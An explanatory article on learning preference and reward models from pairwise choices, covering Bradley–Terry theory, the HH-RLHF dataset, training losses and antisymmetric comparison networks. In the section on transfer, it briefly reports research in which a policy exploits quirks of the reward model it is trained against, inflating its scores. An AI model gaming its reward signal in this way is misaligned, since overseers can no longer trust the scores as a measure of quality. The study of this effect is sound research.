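# Learning human preferences from pairwise choices, and whether the learned preference predicts later outcomes

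## Pairwise choices and what a preference model predicts

A preference model is a computer model that predicts which of two options a person would choose. It learns from pairwise choices, which are records of which option a person picked when shown two. Psychologists and statisticians have worked with such records since the 1920s. Their best-known use today is in training language models, the systems behind AI chatbots. Developers ask people to choose between pairs of replies, fit a preference model to the choices, and then train the chatbot to write replies that the preference model scores highly. They hope that a model that has learned what people pick has also learned something about what is good.

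*Aligning Crowd Feedback via Distributional Preference Reward Modeling* (2024) includes one such choice, about the game of horseshoes. An AI assistant had told a person who wanted to learn the game that it takes two players and six or eight horseshoes. The person asked what else they needed and what the rules were, and got two replies, neither of which included the rules. The first gave the size of a horseshoe (about 3 to 3.5 inches long and an inch thick) and listed two stakes as the other equipment needed. The second described horseshoes as metal or plastic discs of various weights, with the lighter ones being easier for beginners to throw. The person picked the first reply.

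The data records very little of this episode. Each record holds two texts, one labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected", according to the notes from Anthropic, the AI company that published the dataset. The record has no field for a reason, and it is easy to invent reasons for either choice. *Aligning Crowd Feedback via Distributional Preference Reward Modeling* had language models judge the pair in character, and a "strict scientist" favoured the first reply for its precision while a "machine learning engineer" favoured the second for being concise. The record also has no field for the strength of the preference, so a narrow call looks the same as an easy one. Nor does it show what happened next, such as whether the person ever played horseshoes.

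A chosen reply is also not necessarily a good one. *SEAL* (2024), an audit of 160,800 pairs from the same dataset, classed 78% of the chosen replies and 70% of the rejected ones as helpful. A choice is evidence about the difference between two replies, which is often small.

### Why people compare instead of rating

A comparison discards a lot of information, but it doesn't require people to share a scale, as marks out of ten do. Two people who like an answer equally can give it a 7 and a 5, and one person's marks may drift over an afternoon. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) write in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the method is attractive because people find it far easier to state a preference than to assign calibrated scores. Lambert adds, in *Lecture 8* of a course on training language models, that people can reliably tell which of two answers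 is better long before they could write the better one. Some developers collect graded comparisons ("A is much better", "A is slightly better"), but by Lambert's account almost everyone reduces them to chosen and rejected before training.

In 1927, the psychologist Louis Thurstone showed in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* how to derive a scale from pairwise comparisons. He considered things like handwriting specimens and children's drawings, whose quality cannot be measured with a physical instrument. An observer who compares the same two specimens on different occasions does not always give the same verdict, and Thurstone used this inconsistency to measure the difference in quality. The verdict changes often if the two seem about equally good and hardly ever if they are far apart, so the proportion of wins gives the distance between them on the scale.

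To turn proportions into distances, Thurstone assumed that an observer's perception of a specimen's excellence varies from one occasion to the next along a bell curve. In the simplest version of his law, where perceptions of every specimen vary equally, the distance between two specimens is √2 times the point on the standard bell curve that corresponds to the proportion of wins. If an observer picks A over B 75% of the time, A is about 0.95 units above B, where one unit is the standard deviation of the observer's perceptions of a single specimen. Thurstone later called this unit "frankly subjective" in *The Measurement of Value*.

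Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at a similar model in 1952 through work on food tasting. In *Paired Comparisons*, Bradley (1982) recalls an interest in experiments with no natural measuring scale, where tasters also tire quickly and do best with few samples at a time. Bradley and Terry gave each item a positive number, its worth, and made the probability that A beats B equal to A's worth divided by the sum of the two worths. Ernst Zermelo had proposed the same formula for chess players in 1929, and others have rediscovered it since. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) reviews the arguments that lead to it. The same mathematics applies to chess even though "A beats B" there is the result of a game rather than a preference.

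### The Bradley–Terry formula

People who train language models usually write the formula with scores, a score being the logarithm of Bradley and Terry's worth. In words, the chance that a person chooses A over B depends only on A's score minus B's score, and the logistic function converts that difference into a probability. In symbols:

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

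Here r(A) is the score of option A, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to one between 0 and 1 along an S-shaped curve. A score difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Swapping the options flips the sign of the difference and turns 73% into 27%, so the comparison is antisymmetric.

Suppose the horseshoe reply with the dimensions scores 1.4 and the other scores 0.4. The model then predicts that 73% of people would choose the one with the dimensions. Scores of 11.4 and 10.4 would yield the same prediction. Pukdee and colleagues note that the data determine the scores only up to a constant added to all of them, so a high score does not mean that a reply is good in any absolute sense. Because each reply has a single score, the model also treats preferences as transitive, so if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C.

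Thurstone's bell curve and the logistic curve are so close that, in Bradley's experience, they give very similar results. An assumption about people matters more than the choice of curve. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) state it in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* for annotators who compare chatbot replies. Each reply has one fixed value, the same for everybody. Each annotator misjudges that value by some personal amount and picks whichever reply seems higher. If the differences between those errors follow a logistic distribution, the result is the Bradley–Terry formula. The model therefore treats disagreement between people as error in judging a shared value.

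Thurstone thought it safe to pool the judgments of a group only if the group "is not split in some curious way with prejudices". Bradley and Terry's data include a small example of such a split. Two judges tasted roast pork from hogs on three diets, and each compared every pair of diets five times. The first judge chose the first diet in one of its ten comparisons, and the second judge chose it in seven of ten. When the two judges' choices are pooled, the three diets won 8, 12 and 10 of their twenty comparisons, and a statistical test finds no sign that the roasts differ, which describes neither judge well. A preference model trained on many people's choices can also misrepresent the individuals, and its scores alone would not show this.

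### From tasters to language models

The tasters had a handful of roasts and compared each one many times. Public chatbot rankings still work this way. Sun and colleagues cite one that used more than 1.7 million comparisons to rank 130 language models, an average of over 26,000 per model. With that much data, one can simply estimate a separate score for each item.

Replies are different because each one typically appears in only one comparison, and the goal is to score replies that nobody has seen yet. The score therefore has to come from the text. A neural network reads the request and the reply and encodes them as a representation, a vector of numbers inside the network, and a last step converts the representation into a score. The network learns to do this from choices by fitting the formula above to the data. A preference model that gives each option its own score in this way, and whose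 scores developers then use to train another model, is called a reward model.

The representation may contain information that isn't apparent from the score. To check, researchers freeze the model and train a probe, a small classifier whose only input is the representations. If the probe can predict, for example, whether a reply contains a factual error, then the representations contain that information, whether or not it affects the score.

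The usual measure of success is preference accuracy, the share of held-out pairs (pairs not used in training) in which the model picks the option the person chose. A coin flip gets 50%. The highest achievable accuracy can be well below 100%, because people disagree. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that Anthropic's researchers and the workers they had hired agreed only about 63% of the time. On the roughly 320 pairs used for that check, the preference model's picks matched the workers' picks more often than the researchers' picks did. The model is trained to predict the choices of the people who supplied its data, and they may not be the people whose judgment is most wanted.

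Accuracy doesn't measure how confident the model was, so Bai and colleagues also checked whether the predicted probabilities were right. For models trained only on choices about helpfulness, people chose the higher-scored response very nearly as often as the logistic curve predicts for a given score gap.

### The HH-RLHF dataset

The horseshoe pair and the 63% figure both come from the work behind HH-RLHF, a dataset that researchers have repeatedly used to train and test preference models. HH stands for "helpful and harmless", and RLHF stands for "reinforcement learning from human feedback", which means training a language model using scores from a reward model. Each record is a conversation between a person and an AI assistant that ends in two candidate replies, one chosen and one rejected.

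Bai and colleagues recruited workers through two online job platforms and let them talk to language models about whatever they liked. At each assistant turn, the worker saw two replies, picked one, and continued the conversation from it. Each conversation produced about four comparisons. The researchers mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They selected workers by reading samples of their writing, and did not filter them by how well their choices agreed with anyone else's. Early on, roughly 20 workers produced about 80% of the data. Workers could also indicate how strongly they preferred a reply, but the researchers used this only to drop the weakest preferences and counted the rest equally.

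Workers produced the harmlessness data by trying to provoke the assistant into bad behaviour and picking the *more harmful* of its two replies, so that the conversation kept getting worse. The published records use "chosen" in the opposite sense. *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which trains on the dataset, describes the chosen reply as the one judged more helpful and less harmful. In these conversations, the reply the worker picked is therefore marked "rejected". Bai and colleagues later regretted this way of collecting data, which they believe made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless.

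They collected the comparisons in three batches, as the models that wrote the replies improved:

| Batch | Source of the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | A language model with no training on human choices | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | The best of several drafts (usually 16), as ranked by an early preference model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
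| Online | Models trained on preference-model scores, updated about weekly for five weeks | 22,000 | none |

*Enabling Language Models to Implicitly Learn Self-Improvement* (2023) reports about 161,000 training pairs and 8,550 test pairs in the public release of HH-RLHF, but uses only the helpfulness part. *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization* uses both the helpfulness and harmlessness parts but keeps only the last 300 characters of each conversation. Two accuracies reported on HH-RLHF may therefore come from rather different tests.

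### Three meanings of transfer

The question of whether a preference model "transfers" may mean any of three things, and the HH-RLHF work contains a warning about each.

Asking whether a learned preference predicts later outcomes may mean asking whether it predicts other choices, made by different people, between different things or by a different standard. A model trained on the choices of paid workers might not predict votes on Reddit, which another common dataset uses as its record of preference. Bai and colleagues found that models trained mainly on helpfulness did much worse than chance at predicting choices about harmlessness, and the reverse. To do worse than chance, a model must have learned a real pattern that is reversed in the new choices. For example, a polite refusal tends to lose on helpfulness and win on harmlessness. Models trained on both kinds of data could predict both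 kinds of choice. A related question is whether the models' representations are useful for tasks that involve no choice.

A preference model can also be judged by how well it works for training a policy, a model that learns to produce outputs the preference model scores highly. Pukdee and colleagues treat this as a separate question from what can be learned from the choices, because training pushes a policy toward high scores, including undeserved ones. Bai and colleagues split their data in half, trained one preference model on each half, then trained a policy against the first model and scored its outputs with both. The two models agreed well for about the first 150,000 training samples, after which the first model's scores rose above the second's. Both models had learned from the same sort of choices by the same workers, so the gap showed that the policy was exploiting quirks of the particular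 model it was trained against. Preference accuracy on ordinary held-out pairs gives little warning of this, because the replies in those pairs were not written to score highly on that model.

The remaining question is whether a learned preference predicts outcomes, which happen after the choice and can be measured without asking for another preference. Examples include a paper's citations, an experiment's success, or a player's win. Bai and colleagues told their workers that lying isn't helpful, yet the workers often preferred replies containing dead web links, and mostly did not open the links to check. A preference model could perfectly predict the choices of these workers, and of many others like them, while consistently favouring dead links.

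Policies are usually tested by collecting more preferences, so a policy's success doesn't show that it improves outcomes either. In a test by Bai and colleagues, workers preferred their best model's responses to those of professional writers about 57% of the time. This is a respectable result for the training method, although the researchers doubted that it was representative of real-world tasks. The test did not measure whether anyone was better off for following the model's advice.

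A model's success at predicting outcomes also doesn't show that people's choices predict them, because the model may have been trained on the outcomes themselves. Zermelo's formula works on chess results, and a model can similarly be trained on pairs of papers labelled by which drew more citations. Such a model may predict outcomes very well without any data on people's choices.

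## How a score is learned from choices

A reward model usually starts out as a language model, whose last layer converts the representation of a text into a probability for every possible next word. Developers remove that layer and put in one that outputs a single number, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes in a survey of fast decision-making models. If h is the representation of a prompt (the person's request, plus any conversation before it) together with a reply, the reply's score is

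r = w·h + b

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and w·h is the sum of each weight times its number. The constant b shifts every score equally. The weights start out arbitrary, so the first scores mean nothing. Training adjusts the weights, and usually the rest of the network as well, until the scores fit people's choices.

### One training step

Take the horseshoe pair, in which the person chose the reply with the dimensions. The network reads the prompt with the chosen reply and produces a score. The same network, with the same weights, then reads the prompt with the rejected reply and produces another. Subtracting the rejected reply's score from the chosen reply's gives the gap d, and the logistic function turns d into the probability that the model gave to the choice the person actually made. The loss, which is the number that training tries to reduce, is the negative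 logarithm of that probability:

loss = −ln σ(d), where d = r(chosen) − r(rejected)

Suppose both replies start with a score of 0. The gap d is then 0, the probability is 50%, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.693. The gradient, the rate at which the loss changes as the gap changes, is σ(d) − 1, or −0.5 here, so widening the gap slightly lowers the loss by about half as much. The update pushes the chosen reply's score up and the rejected reply's score down with equal strength. If the scores could move freely and the step size were 0.1, they would become 0.05 and −0.05. The model would then give the person's choice a probability of 52.5%, and the loss would be 0.644.

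Later steps depend on how well the model already predicts the choice:

| Gap d | Probability given to the actual choice | Loss | Size of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 5% | 3.049 | 0.953 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.049 | 0.047 |

Pairs that the model already predicts correctly with confidence have little effect on further training, which concentrates on the rest. This is useful when the remaining pairs are difficult, but less useful when the annotator clicked the wrong button, because a wrong label has nearly the maximum effect on an update when the model confidently predicts the opposite choice.

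In a real network, each update changes the weights that produce every reply's score, so a choice about horseshoes slightly changes the scores of replies about chess. Because the weights are shared, the model can score replies that nobody has compared.

It also makes the size of a step depend on the distance between the two replies' representations, as well as on the model's error. For the weights w, the gradient is σ(d) − 1 multiplied by the difference between those representations. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Distance Distracts* that two replies with nearly identical representations, such as a correct piece of code and a version with one logical error, produce only a weak update, even when the model ranks them the wrong way round. A refusal and a compliant answer to a harmful request are much further apart and produce a strong update. Among pairs on which a model was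 about equally wrong, the gradients grew with the distance. On RewardBench, a common test set for reward models, the pairs about reasoning had both the smallest distances and the weakest gradients.

To correct this, Xie and colleagues divide each pair's loss by the distance between its representations, relative to a running average. They tested the method on each combination of two language models and two datasets. Across the four experiments, accuracy on the reasoning pairs rose by 3 to 8 percentage points and average accuracy by 1 to 2. But accuracy fell in some cases, including a drop of over two points on ordinary chat pairs in one experiment.

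### A prediction about options that never met

Suppose a person picks A over B in three of four comparisons, picks B over C in three of four, and never compares A with C. The loss over these comparisons is lowest when the model's probabilities match these shares, so the model should give A a 75% chance against B, and B a 75% chance against C.

A 75% chance means odds of 3 to 1. In the Bradley–Terry model, the score gap is the logarithm of the odds, so each of the two gaps is ln 3, or about 1.10. If C's score is 0, then B's is 1.10 and A's is 2.20. The gap between A and C is 2.20, and σ(2.20) is 0.90, so the model predicts that the person will choose A over C 90% of the time.

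That 90% comes from assuming that all three options sit on one scale, on which gaps add up. No comparison in the data supports the figure. Thurstone's bell curve shares the assumption and gives 91%. The same eight records could have come from a person who would choose A and C equally often, or from one who would usually choose C over A, a pattern of choices that no set of scores can represent.

### Scores have no fixed zero

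Setting C's score to 0 was arbitrary, because the choices determine only the differences between scores. In w·h + b, the constant b is added to every score, so it cancels when the program subtracts one score from the other.

Scores for replies can shift more freely, because people normally compare two replies to the same prompt. Adding 10 to the scores of all replies to a prompt about horseshoes and subtracting 3 from those of all replies to a prompt about taxes changes no predictions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, states this as a formal proposition. If a horseshoe reply scores 1.4 and a tax reply scores 5.2, the choices are no evidence that the tax reply is better.

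This causes trouble when developers combine several reward models, for example by taking the lowest score to guard against any one model scoring a response too high. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) notes that the minimum is meaningless if each model's scores for the prompt are shifted by a different constant. Its solution is a small penalty on the square of the sum of the two scores in each pair, which pulls their average toward zero. *PerSPL* (2026) examines a similar penalty, and its results are consistent with the penalty affecting how scores compare across prompts rather than directly affecting comparisons within a prompt.

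Developers also use reward models to pick the best replies from a large pool of answers to different prompts, and the constants then determine which prompts do well. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested how much this matters, using six reward models and a dataset of replies that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. For each prompt, they had other language models write twelve more replies, averaged the reward model's scores for these, and subtracted that average from the scores of the original replies. This can't change the order of replies to the same prompt. The researchers then selected the top-scoring 30% of the whole pool, with and without the subtraction. Without it, the selected replies had mean ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection. Subtracting the average lowered the mean rating for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points.

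The constants therefore carried information about quality, even though the loss doesn't determine them. Three of the six models had learned from ratings, which do set an absolute level, but the two largest falls came from models trained on pairwise preferences. A plausible explanation is that one network scores every reply, so training that raises the score of a winning reply to one prompt tends to raise the scores of good replies to others. Nothing in the training guarantees this, and you can't tell from preference accuracy whether it has happened. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also trained pairs of small models that differed only in whether the loss included the error in each prompt's average score. At the larger of two sizes, the models without that term were slightly better at ordering replies to the same prompt (76.1% of pairs correct, against 75.3%), but the replies they selected from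 the pool had ratings 0.12 points lower.

### What a set of comparisons contains

Researchers usually assume that scores exist and then estimate them. Pukdee and colleagues instead start from the data. For each prompt and each pair of replies that people compared, the data contain the share of comparisons that each reply won. They call these shares the conditional preference distribution. In the three-item example, its two numbers are 75% for A over B and 75% for B over C.

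A single score per reply can reproduce these shares exactly if and only if each reply can be given a positive number so that the odds in every compared pair equal the ratio of the two numbers. These numbers are the worths that Bradley and Terry gave their items. For example, if the odds are 3 to 1 for A over B and 3 to 1 for B over C, and A and C are also compared, the odds for A over C must be 9 to 1.

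This is hard to check directly in a dataset where pairs rarely repeat, so Pukdee and colleagues prove a condition on how the data were generated. If, for a given prompt, winning replies come from one source and losing replies from another, and each record combines independent draws from the two, then scores can reproduce the shares exactly. One suitable score is the logarithm of the ratio of a reply's frequency among the winners to its frequency among the losers. For example, a reply that makes up 6% of the winners and 2% of the losers scores ln 3. The converse is weaker. If scores fit the shares, then some dataset with independent draws would have the same shares, but the actual data may have been generated differently.

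Some developers write good and bad replies separately and then pair them, which satisfies the condition by design. Others edit the losing reply to produce the winning one, so the winner depends heavily on the loser. Pukdee and colleagues treat this dependence as a warning that the Bradley–Terry model may be wrong for the data.

### What the fit recovers when no scores fit

Suppose the person in the example now compares A with C four times and picks each twice. No scores can give 75%, 75% and 50%. The lowest loss comes from two equal gaps of about 0.34, with these results:

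| Pair | Observed share | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 75% | 58% |
| B over C | 75% | 58% |
| A over C | 50% | 67% |

The fitted model's predictions are wrong for every pair, but they match each option's total wins (5 for A, 4 for B and 3 for C), and the model ranks the options in that order.

Pukdee and colleagues prove in general that this compromise minimizes a weighted average, over the compared pairs, of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true choice probabilities and the model's, because the expected loss equals that average plus a constant. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and is zero only when they are identical. Fitting therefore selects the Bradley–Terry model closest to the true probabilities by this weighted average. When scores can reproduce the true probabilities,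 fitting recovers those probabilities.

This average weights each pair by how often people compared it. When no scores fit every pair, the result therefore depends on which pairs the developers chose to show, as well as on what people prefer. If the person had compared A with C four hundred times and still split evenly, the fit would give A and C nearly equal scores and fit the other two pairs even worse.

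More data doesn't fix this. In an experiment with artificial choices, Pukdee and colleagues built one set of choice probabilities that scores can reproduce and another that they can't. Both sets had the same nearest Bradley–Terry model. As the number of comparisons increased from 128 to about 131,000, the learned scores in both cases moved steadily toward that model's scores. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points for the set that scores can reproduce, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 for the other.

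### How much data it takes

Even when suitable scores exist, a finite dataset gives only estimates of them. Pukdee and colleagues show that two properties determine how well these estimates rank the options in new pairs.

The margin is the gap between two replies' true scores. If the error in the estimated gap is smaller than the margin, the estimate ranks the replies correctly, so rough estimates are enough for pairs with wide margins.

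Connectivity describes how well the comparisons tie the replies together. In a well-connected dataset, two scoring functions that disagree about the replies to be ranked later also disagree about the comparisons in the data, so the comparisons can be used to distinguish them. Connectivity is the worst-case ratio of the disagreement on the training comparisons to the disagreement on the test replies. In the three-item example, B links A to C. Without the comparisons between B and C, C's score could be anything and the connectivity would be zero. Under Pukdee and colleagues' formula for items with separate scores, spreading the same number of comparisons evenly over all three pairs instead of two doubles the connectivity from 1.5 to 3.

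Their theorem combines the two. For any threshold k, and with high probability,

accuracy ≥ (share of test pairs with a margin of at least k) − D × complexity / (k² × connectivity)

Accuracy here means agreement with the true order, and D is a constant. The complexity term is larger for more flexible models and shrinks as the data grow.

To test this, Pukdee and colleagues simulated 16 items with known true scores. They first spaced the scores evenly, keeping the order but widening the narrowest gaps. When data were scarce, models trained on choices generated from the respaced scores were much more accurate, especially on the closest pairs. The advantage shrank with more data. They then kept the true scores fixed and varied which items appeared as losers. Losers that were nearly always terrible or nearly always excellent led to low connectivity and poor accuracy. High connectivity did not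 guarantee high accuracy, which fits a bound that describes the worst case. Choosing the losers to maximise connectivity helped only when the margins were already wide.

They also trained scores on 10,000 pairs from each of four real datasets, using frozen representations from one language model. They tested all the scores on pairs from UltraFeedback, a collection of general instruction-following tasks. Of the training datasets, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF lean toward safety, and SHP comes from Reddit votes.

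| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity to the test pairs (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

Margin alone would put SHP last, and connectivity helps explain why it came second. But the comparison covers only four datasets, and HH-RLHF did slightly worse than PKU-SafeRLHF despite having almost four times its connectivity. The test labels came from another reward model, so the accuracies measure agreement with that model rather than with people.

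### Why one comparison per reply can be enough

A dataset of N replies typically has only N/2 comparisons, which is too few to estimate a separate score for each reply. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) notes that estimating N separate scores takes a number of comparisons that grows at least as fast as N log N. With only N/2, the replies would form isolated pairs, so scores could not be compared across pairs. Even within a pair, the data would not give a usable gap between the two scores, because the winner has won 100% of its comparisons and the best-fitting gap for that record is infinite.

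The method works because the scores are linked. Sun and colleagues compare it to predicting the strength of a sports team that has yet to play from facts such as its line-up and funding. In 1973 the statistician Springall modelled each Bradley–Terry score as a weighted sum of such facts, which turns the fit into ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two competitors' facts. A reply's representation takes the place of these facts, so the scores of two replies are linked if their representations have features in common, even if nobody compared the two.

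Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network trained in this way converges to the true scores, up to a constant, as the number of comparisons grows. The proof assumes that the true score changes smoothly with the representation and that nearly certain choices are rare. Nearly certain choices are a problem because they make the exact gap between two replies' scores harder to learn, although they make the order easier to learn. For example, win rates of 99% and 99.9% are hard to tell apart, yet they correspond to gaps of 4.6 and 6.9.

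The guaranteed error bound shrinks too slowly to explain why the method works in practice. It falls roughly as the number of comparisons raised to a negative exponent, which depends on the length of the representation. For a representation of 2,048 numbers and a moderately smooth score, the exponent can be as close to zero as −0.001, so a millionfold increase in data would barely improve the bound. Real reward models learn from tens of thousands of comparisons, presumably because the score depends on far fewer features than there are numbers in the representation.

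Sun and colleagues also question whether the Bradley–Terry loss is necessary. To pick the best of several replies, a reward model only has to rank them correctly, without getting the exact probabilities right. They therefore tried a simpler method, which splits up the pairs, labels each reply as a winner or a loser, and trains an ordinary classifier to predict the label. The classifier's log-odds serve as the score. They compared the methods in over 12,000 runs on the HH-RLHF prompts, using each learned score to select the best of 500 replies. The classifiers generally did better, but the Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

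The labels came from existing reward models, with simulated errors added. These errors followed the logistic formula, so the data satisfied the Bradley–Terry models' assumption, but those models still did worse in many of these comparisons. Human errors may follow another pattern.

In further runs, Sun and colleagues paired replies to *different* prompts. This also fixes the prompts' constants relative to one another, which ordinary comparisons leave undetermined. The resulting reward models selected better replies, and the benefit was largest when the replies to each prompt were of similar quality. In the longer version of their work, Sun and colleagues explain that replies to different prompts tend to differ more, so the labels contain fewer errors. If the true scores of replies to a prompt have a standard deviation of 1, a simulated annotator who follows the Bradley–Terry formula gets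 about 67% of pairs right, compared with 78% if the standard deviation is 2. A reward model can score an answer about horseshoes against one about taxes, but the experiments don't show whether people could compare them sensibly.

### Models that read both options

All these methods score each reply separately. The main alternative is a joint model, which takes the prompt and both replies as a single text input and predicts which reply the person would choose. It can compare the replies directly, and it can represent preferences that don't fit on a single scale.

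Many joint models are language models that can still write text. *Reward Auditor* (2025) describes the usual procedure. The model receives instructions, the prompt and the two replies, writes an explanation, and ends with a verdict of A or B. The log probability it assigns to the verdict can serve as a score. Some versions give only the verdict, according to *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (2025). Versions that write explanations can reach different verdicts on different runs, so some developers have the model judge a pair several times and take a vote. People can inspect the explanations, but *CAMEL* (2026) notes that longer outputs require more computation.

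A judge can be much more accurate when it sees the options together. *OpenDeepThink* (2026) tested one language model as a judge on 500 pairs of programming solutions, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. When the model judged each solution alone, it was right about both members of a pair 59% of the time. It recognised 96% of the correct solutions but only 62% of the incorrect ones. When it saw both solutions together, it picked the correct one 86% of the time. The comparison somewhat favours the joint method, since guessing would score 50% there but only 25% when judging the solutions separately. The labels came from running the programs on tests, so the experiment concerns correctness rather than human choice.

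The evidence from preference data is mixed on whether scalar or generative reward models work better. *RRC* (2026) trained a scalar reward model and a generative one (a model that writes out its verdict) from the same small language model and the same choices. The generative model ranked replies much better, but using its probabilities as scores to train a policy gave only marginal improvements. In *RMGAP* (2026), which tests reward models on diverse preferences, scalar models did better, and one of the strongest had a pairwise accuracy of about 70%. *RRC* is a cleaner test of the method itself because *RMGAP* compared finished models with different training histories, but *RRC* used only one small language model.

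Joint models also take more computation to use on many options. Ranking 40 solutions takes 40 scores from a scalar model, but comparing every pair with a joint model takes 780 judgments. *OpenDeepThink* collected all 780 in one experiment, then fitted a Bradley–Terry model to samples of them to get a ranking. A joint model's judgment may also depend on the order of the options, because swapping them changes the input text. With a scalar model, swapping two options exactly reverses the difference between their scores.

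## Antisymmetric architectures and how they are built

Developers can also build joint models whose comparisons reverse exactly when the options change places. To define this property, let s(A,B) be the score that a model outputs when A comes first and B second. A positive score favours the first option, and σ converts the score into a probability as before. The comparison is antisymmetric if, for every pair of options,

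s(A,B) = −s(B,A)

This property keeps the model's probabilities consistent. With A first, the model gives A a probability of σ(s(A,B)). With B first, it gives B a probability of σ(s(B,A)). The person picks exactly one of the two, so these probabilities should sum to one. For any number t,

σ(t) + σ(−t) = e^t / (e^t + 1) + 1 / (1 + e^t) = 1

Setting t to s(A,B) shows that an antisymmetric score passes this test. The reverse also holds. If the probabilities sum to one, s(B,A) must equal −s(A,B), because σ never gives two different scores the same probability. An option paired with an exact copy of itself must score 0, the only number equal to its own negative, and a score of 0 gives a probability of 50%.

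### Content and order

Any comparison score, antisymmetric or not, is the sum of two parts:

content part = ½ [s(A,B) − s(B,A)]

order part = ½ [s(A,B) + s(B,A)]

Swapping the options flips the sign of the content part and leaves the order part unchanged. This is the only split with that property, because if s(A,B) = c + o and the swap changes only the sign of c, then s(B,A) = −c + o, and solving the two equations for c and o gives the formulas above.

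Suppose a model outputs s(A,B) = 2.0 and s(B,A) = 0.6. Both scores are positive, so the model picks whichever option comes first, giving A a probability of 88% in one order and B 65% in the other. These sum to 153% rather than 100%. The content part of the score is (2.0 − 0.6)/2 = 0.7, and the order part is (2.0 + 0.6)/2 = 1.3. The content part favors A, but the order part is nearly twice as large, so the model still picks B when B comes first. The content part alone would give A 67% in either order.

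A comparison is antisymmetric when the order part is zero for every pair. An average of zero isn't enough, because a model could favour the first reply when both are long and the second when both are short. For the same reason, developers can't make a model antisymmetric by subtracting its average order bias.

Order sometimes affects the outcome. In chess, White moves first and wins more often, so a model of chess results needs an order part if the order of the players records who played White. A model that predicts which of two replies is better does not need an order part, because the order in which the replies are listed does not affect their quality.

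### Subtracting scores or features

The simplest antisymmetric comparison is the difference in scores that scalar reward models use, r(A) − r(B). Its order part is always zero. It can represent any ranking, but it can't represent a cycle of preferences, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. That cycle would need r(A) − r(B), r(B) − r(C), and r(C) − r(A) all to be positive, but the differences around any loop sum to zero.

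A network could instead subtract whole lists of features, which looks more flexible. DirectRanker, a model introduced in *Pairwise Learning to Rank by Neural Networks Revisited* (Köppel, Segner and colleagues, 2019), does this to rank documents by relevance to a search. One network, f, reads each document separately and outputs a list of features. DirectRanker subtracts one list from the other and passes the result to a single output neuron, which takes a weighted sum with no added constant (no bias) and applies an activation function τ. This function must be odd, so that τ(−t) = −τ(t), and must preserve the sign of its input.

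Their theorem states that under these conditions the comparison is antisymmetric and transitive, and gives 0 for two identical documents. The proof takes one line of algebra. If w is the neuron's list of weights, then

s(A,B) = τ(w·(f(A) − f(B))) = τ(w·f(A) − w·f(B)) = τ(g(A) − g(B))

where g(A) is short for w·f(A), a single number. Swapping A and B flips the sign inside τ, and τ passes the flip on. If g(A) is at least g(B) and g(B) is at least g(C), then g(A) is at least g(C), so the comparison is transitive.

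The proof also shows that DirectRanker compares two documents by the difference of their scores, because the output neuron merges the features from f, however many there are, into one number per document. If τ(t) is tanh(t/2) and training uses the usual logarithmic loss and gradient descent, the model is RankNet, an earlier ranking network. Since tanh(t/2) = 2σ(t) − 1, its output is the Bradley–Terry probability rescaled to run from −1 to 1, so 73% becomes 0.46.

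A bias in the output neuron would bring back the order part. If τ leaves its input unchanged, a weighted difference of 0.7 and a bias of 1.3 give an output of 0.7 + 1.3 = 2.0 in one order and −0.7 + 1.3 = 0.6 in the other, as in the example above. Biases inside f don't bring the order part back, because both documents pass through the same network.

Köppel and colleagues also prove that DirectRanker can approximate any consistent ranking of a finite set of documents, although g may have to be very complicated. Because the model is antisymmetric, developers can always put the more relevant document first during training without the network learning to prefer whichever document comes first. And because it is transitive, they don't need to pair very relevant documents with very irrelevant ones, as long as they pair each document with some from the neighbouring grades of relevance.

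The theorem depends on there being only one neuron after the subtraction. Give three options the features A = (3, 1, 2), B = (2, 3, 1) and C = (1, 2, 3), and let a layer of bias-free tanh neurons process each difference before the output neuron adds them up. A minus B is (1, −2, 1). A plain sum would be 0, but tanh compresses the large loss more than the small gains:

tanh(1) + tanh(−2) + tanh(1) = 0.76 − 0.96 + 0.76 = 0.56

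B minus C and C minus A contain the same three numbers as A minus B in a different order, so A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 0.56. Every step of the computation is an odd function, so the comparison is still antisymmetric, but it is no longer transitive.

### Reading both options together

A network can also take both options as a single input and still be antisymmetric, if its weights come in mirrored pairs. Gerald Tesauro built symmetry into a network for comparing backgammon moves in the late 1980s. *SortNet* (Rigutini, Papini and colleagues, 2023) uses a network with one hidden layer and two outputs. One output estimates the chance that the first option is better, and the other estimates the chance that the second is.

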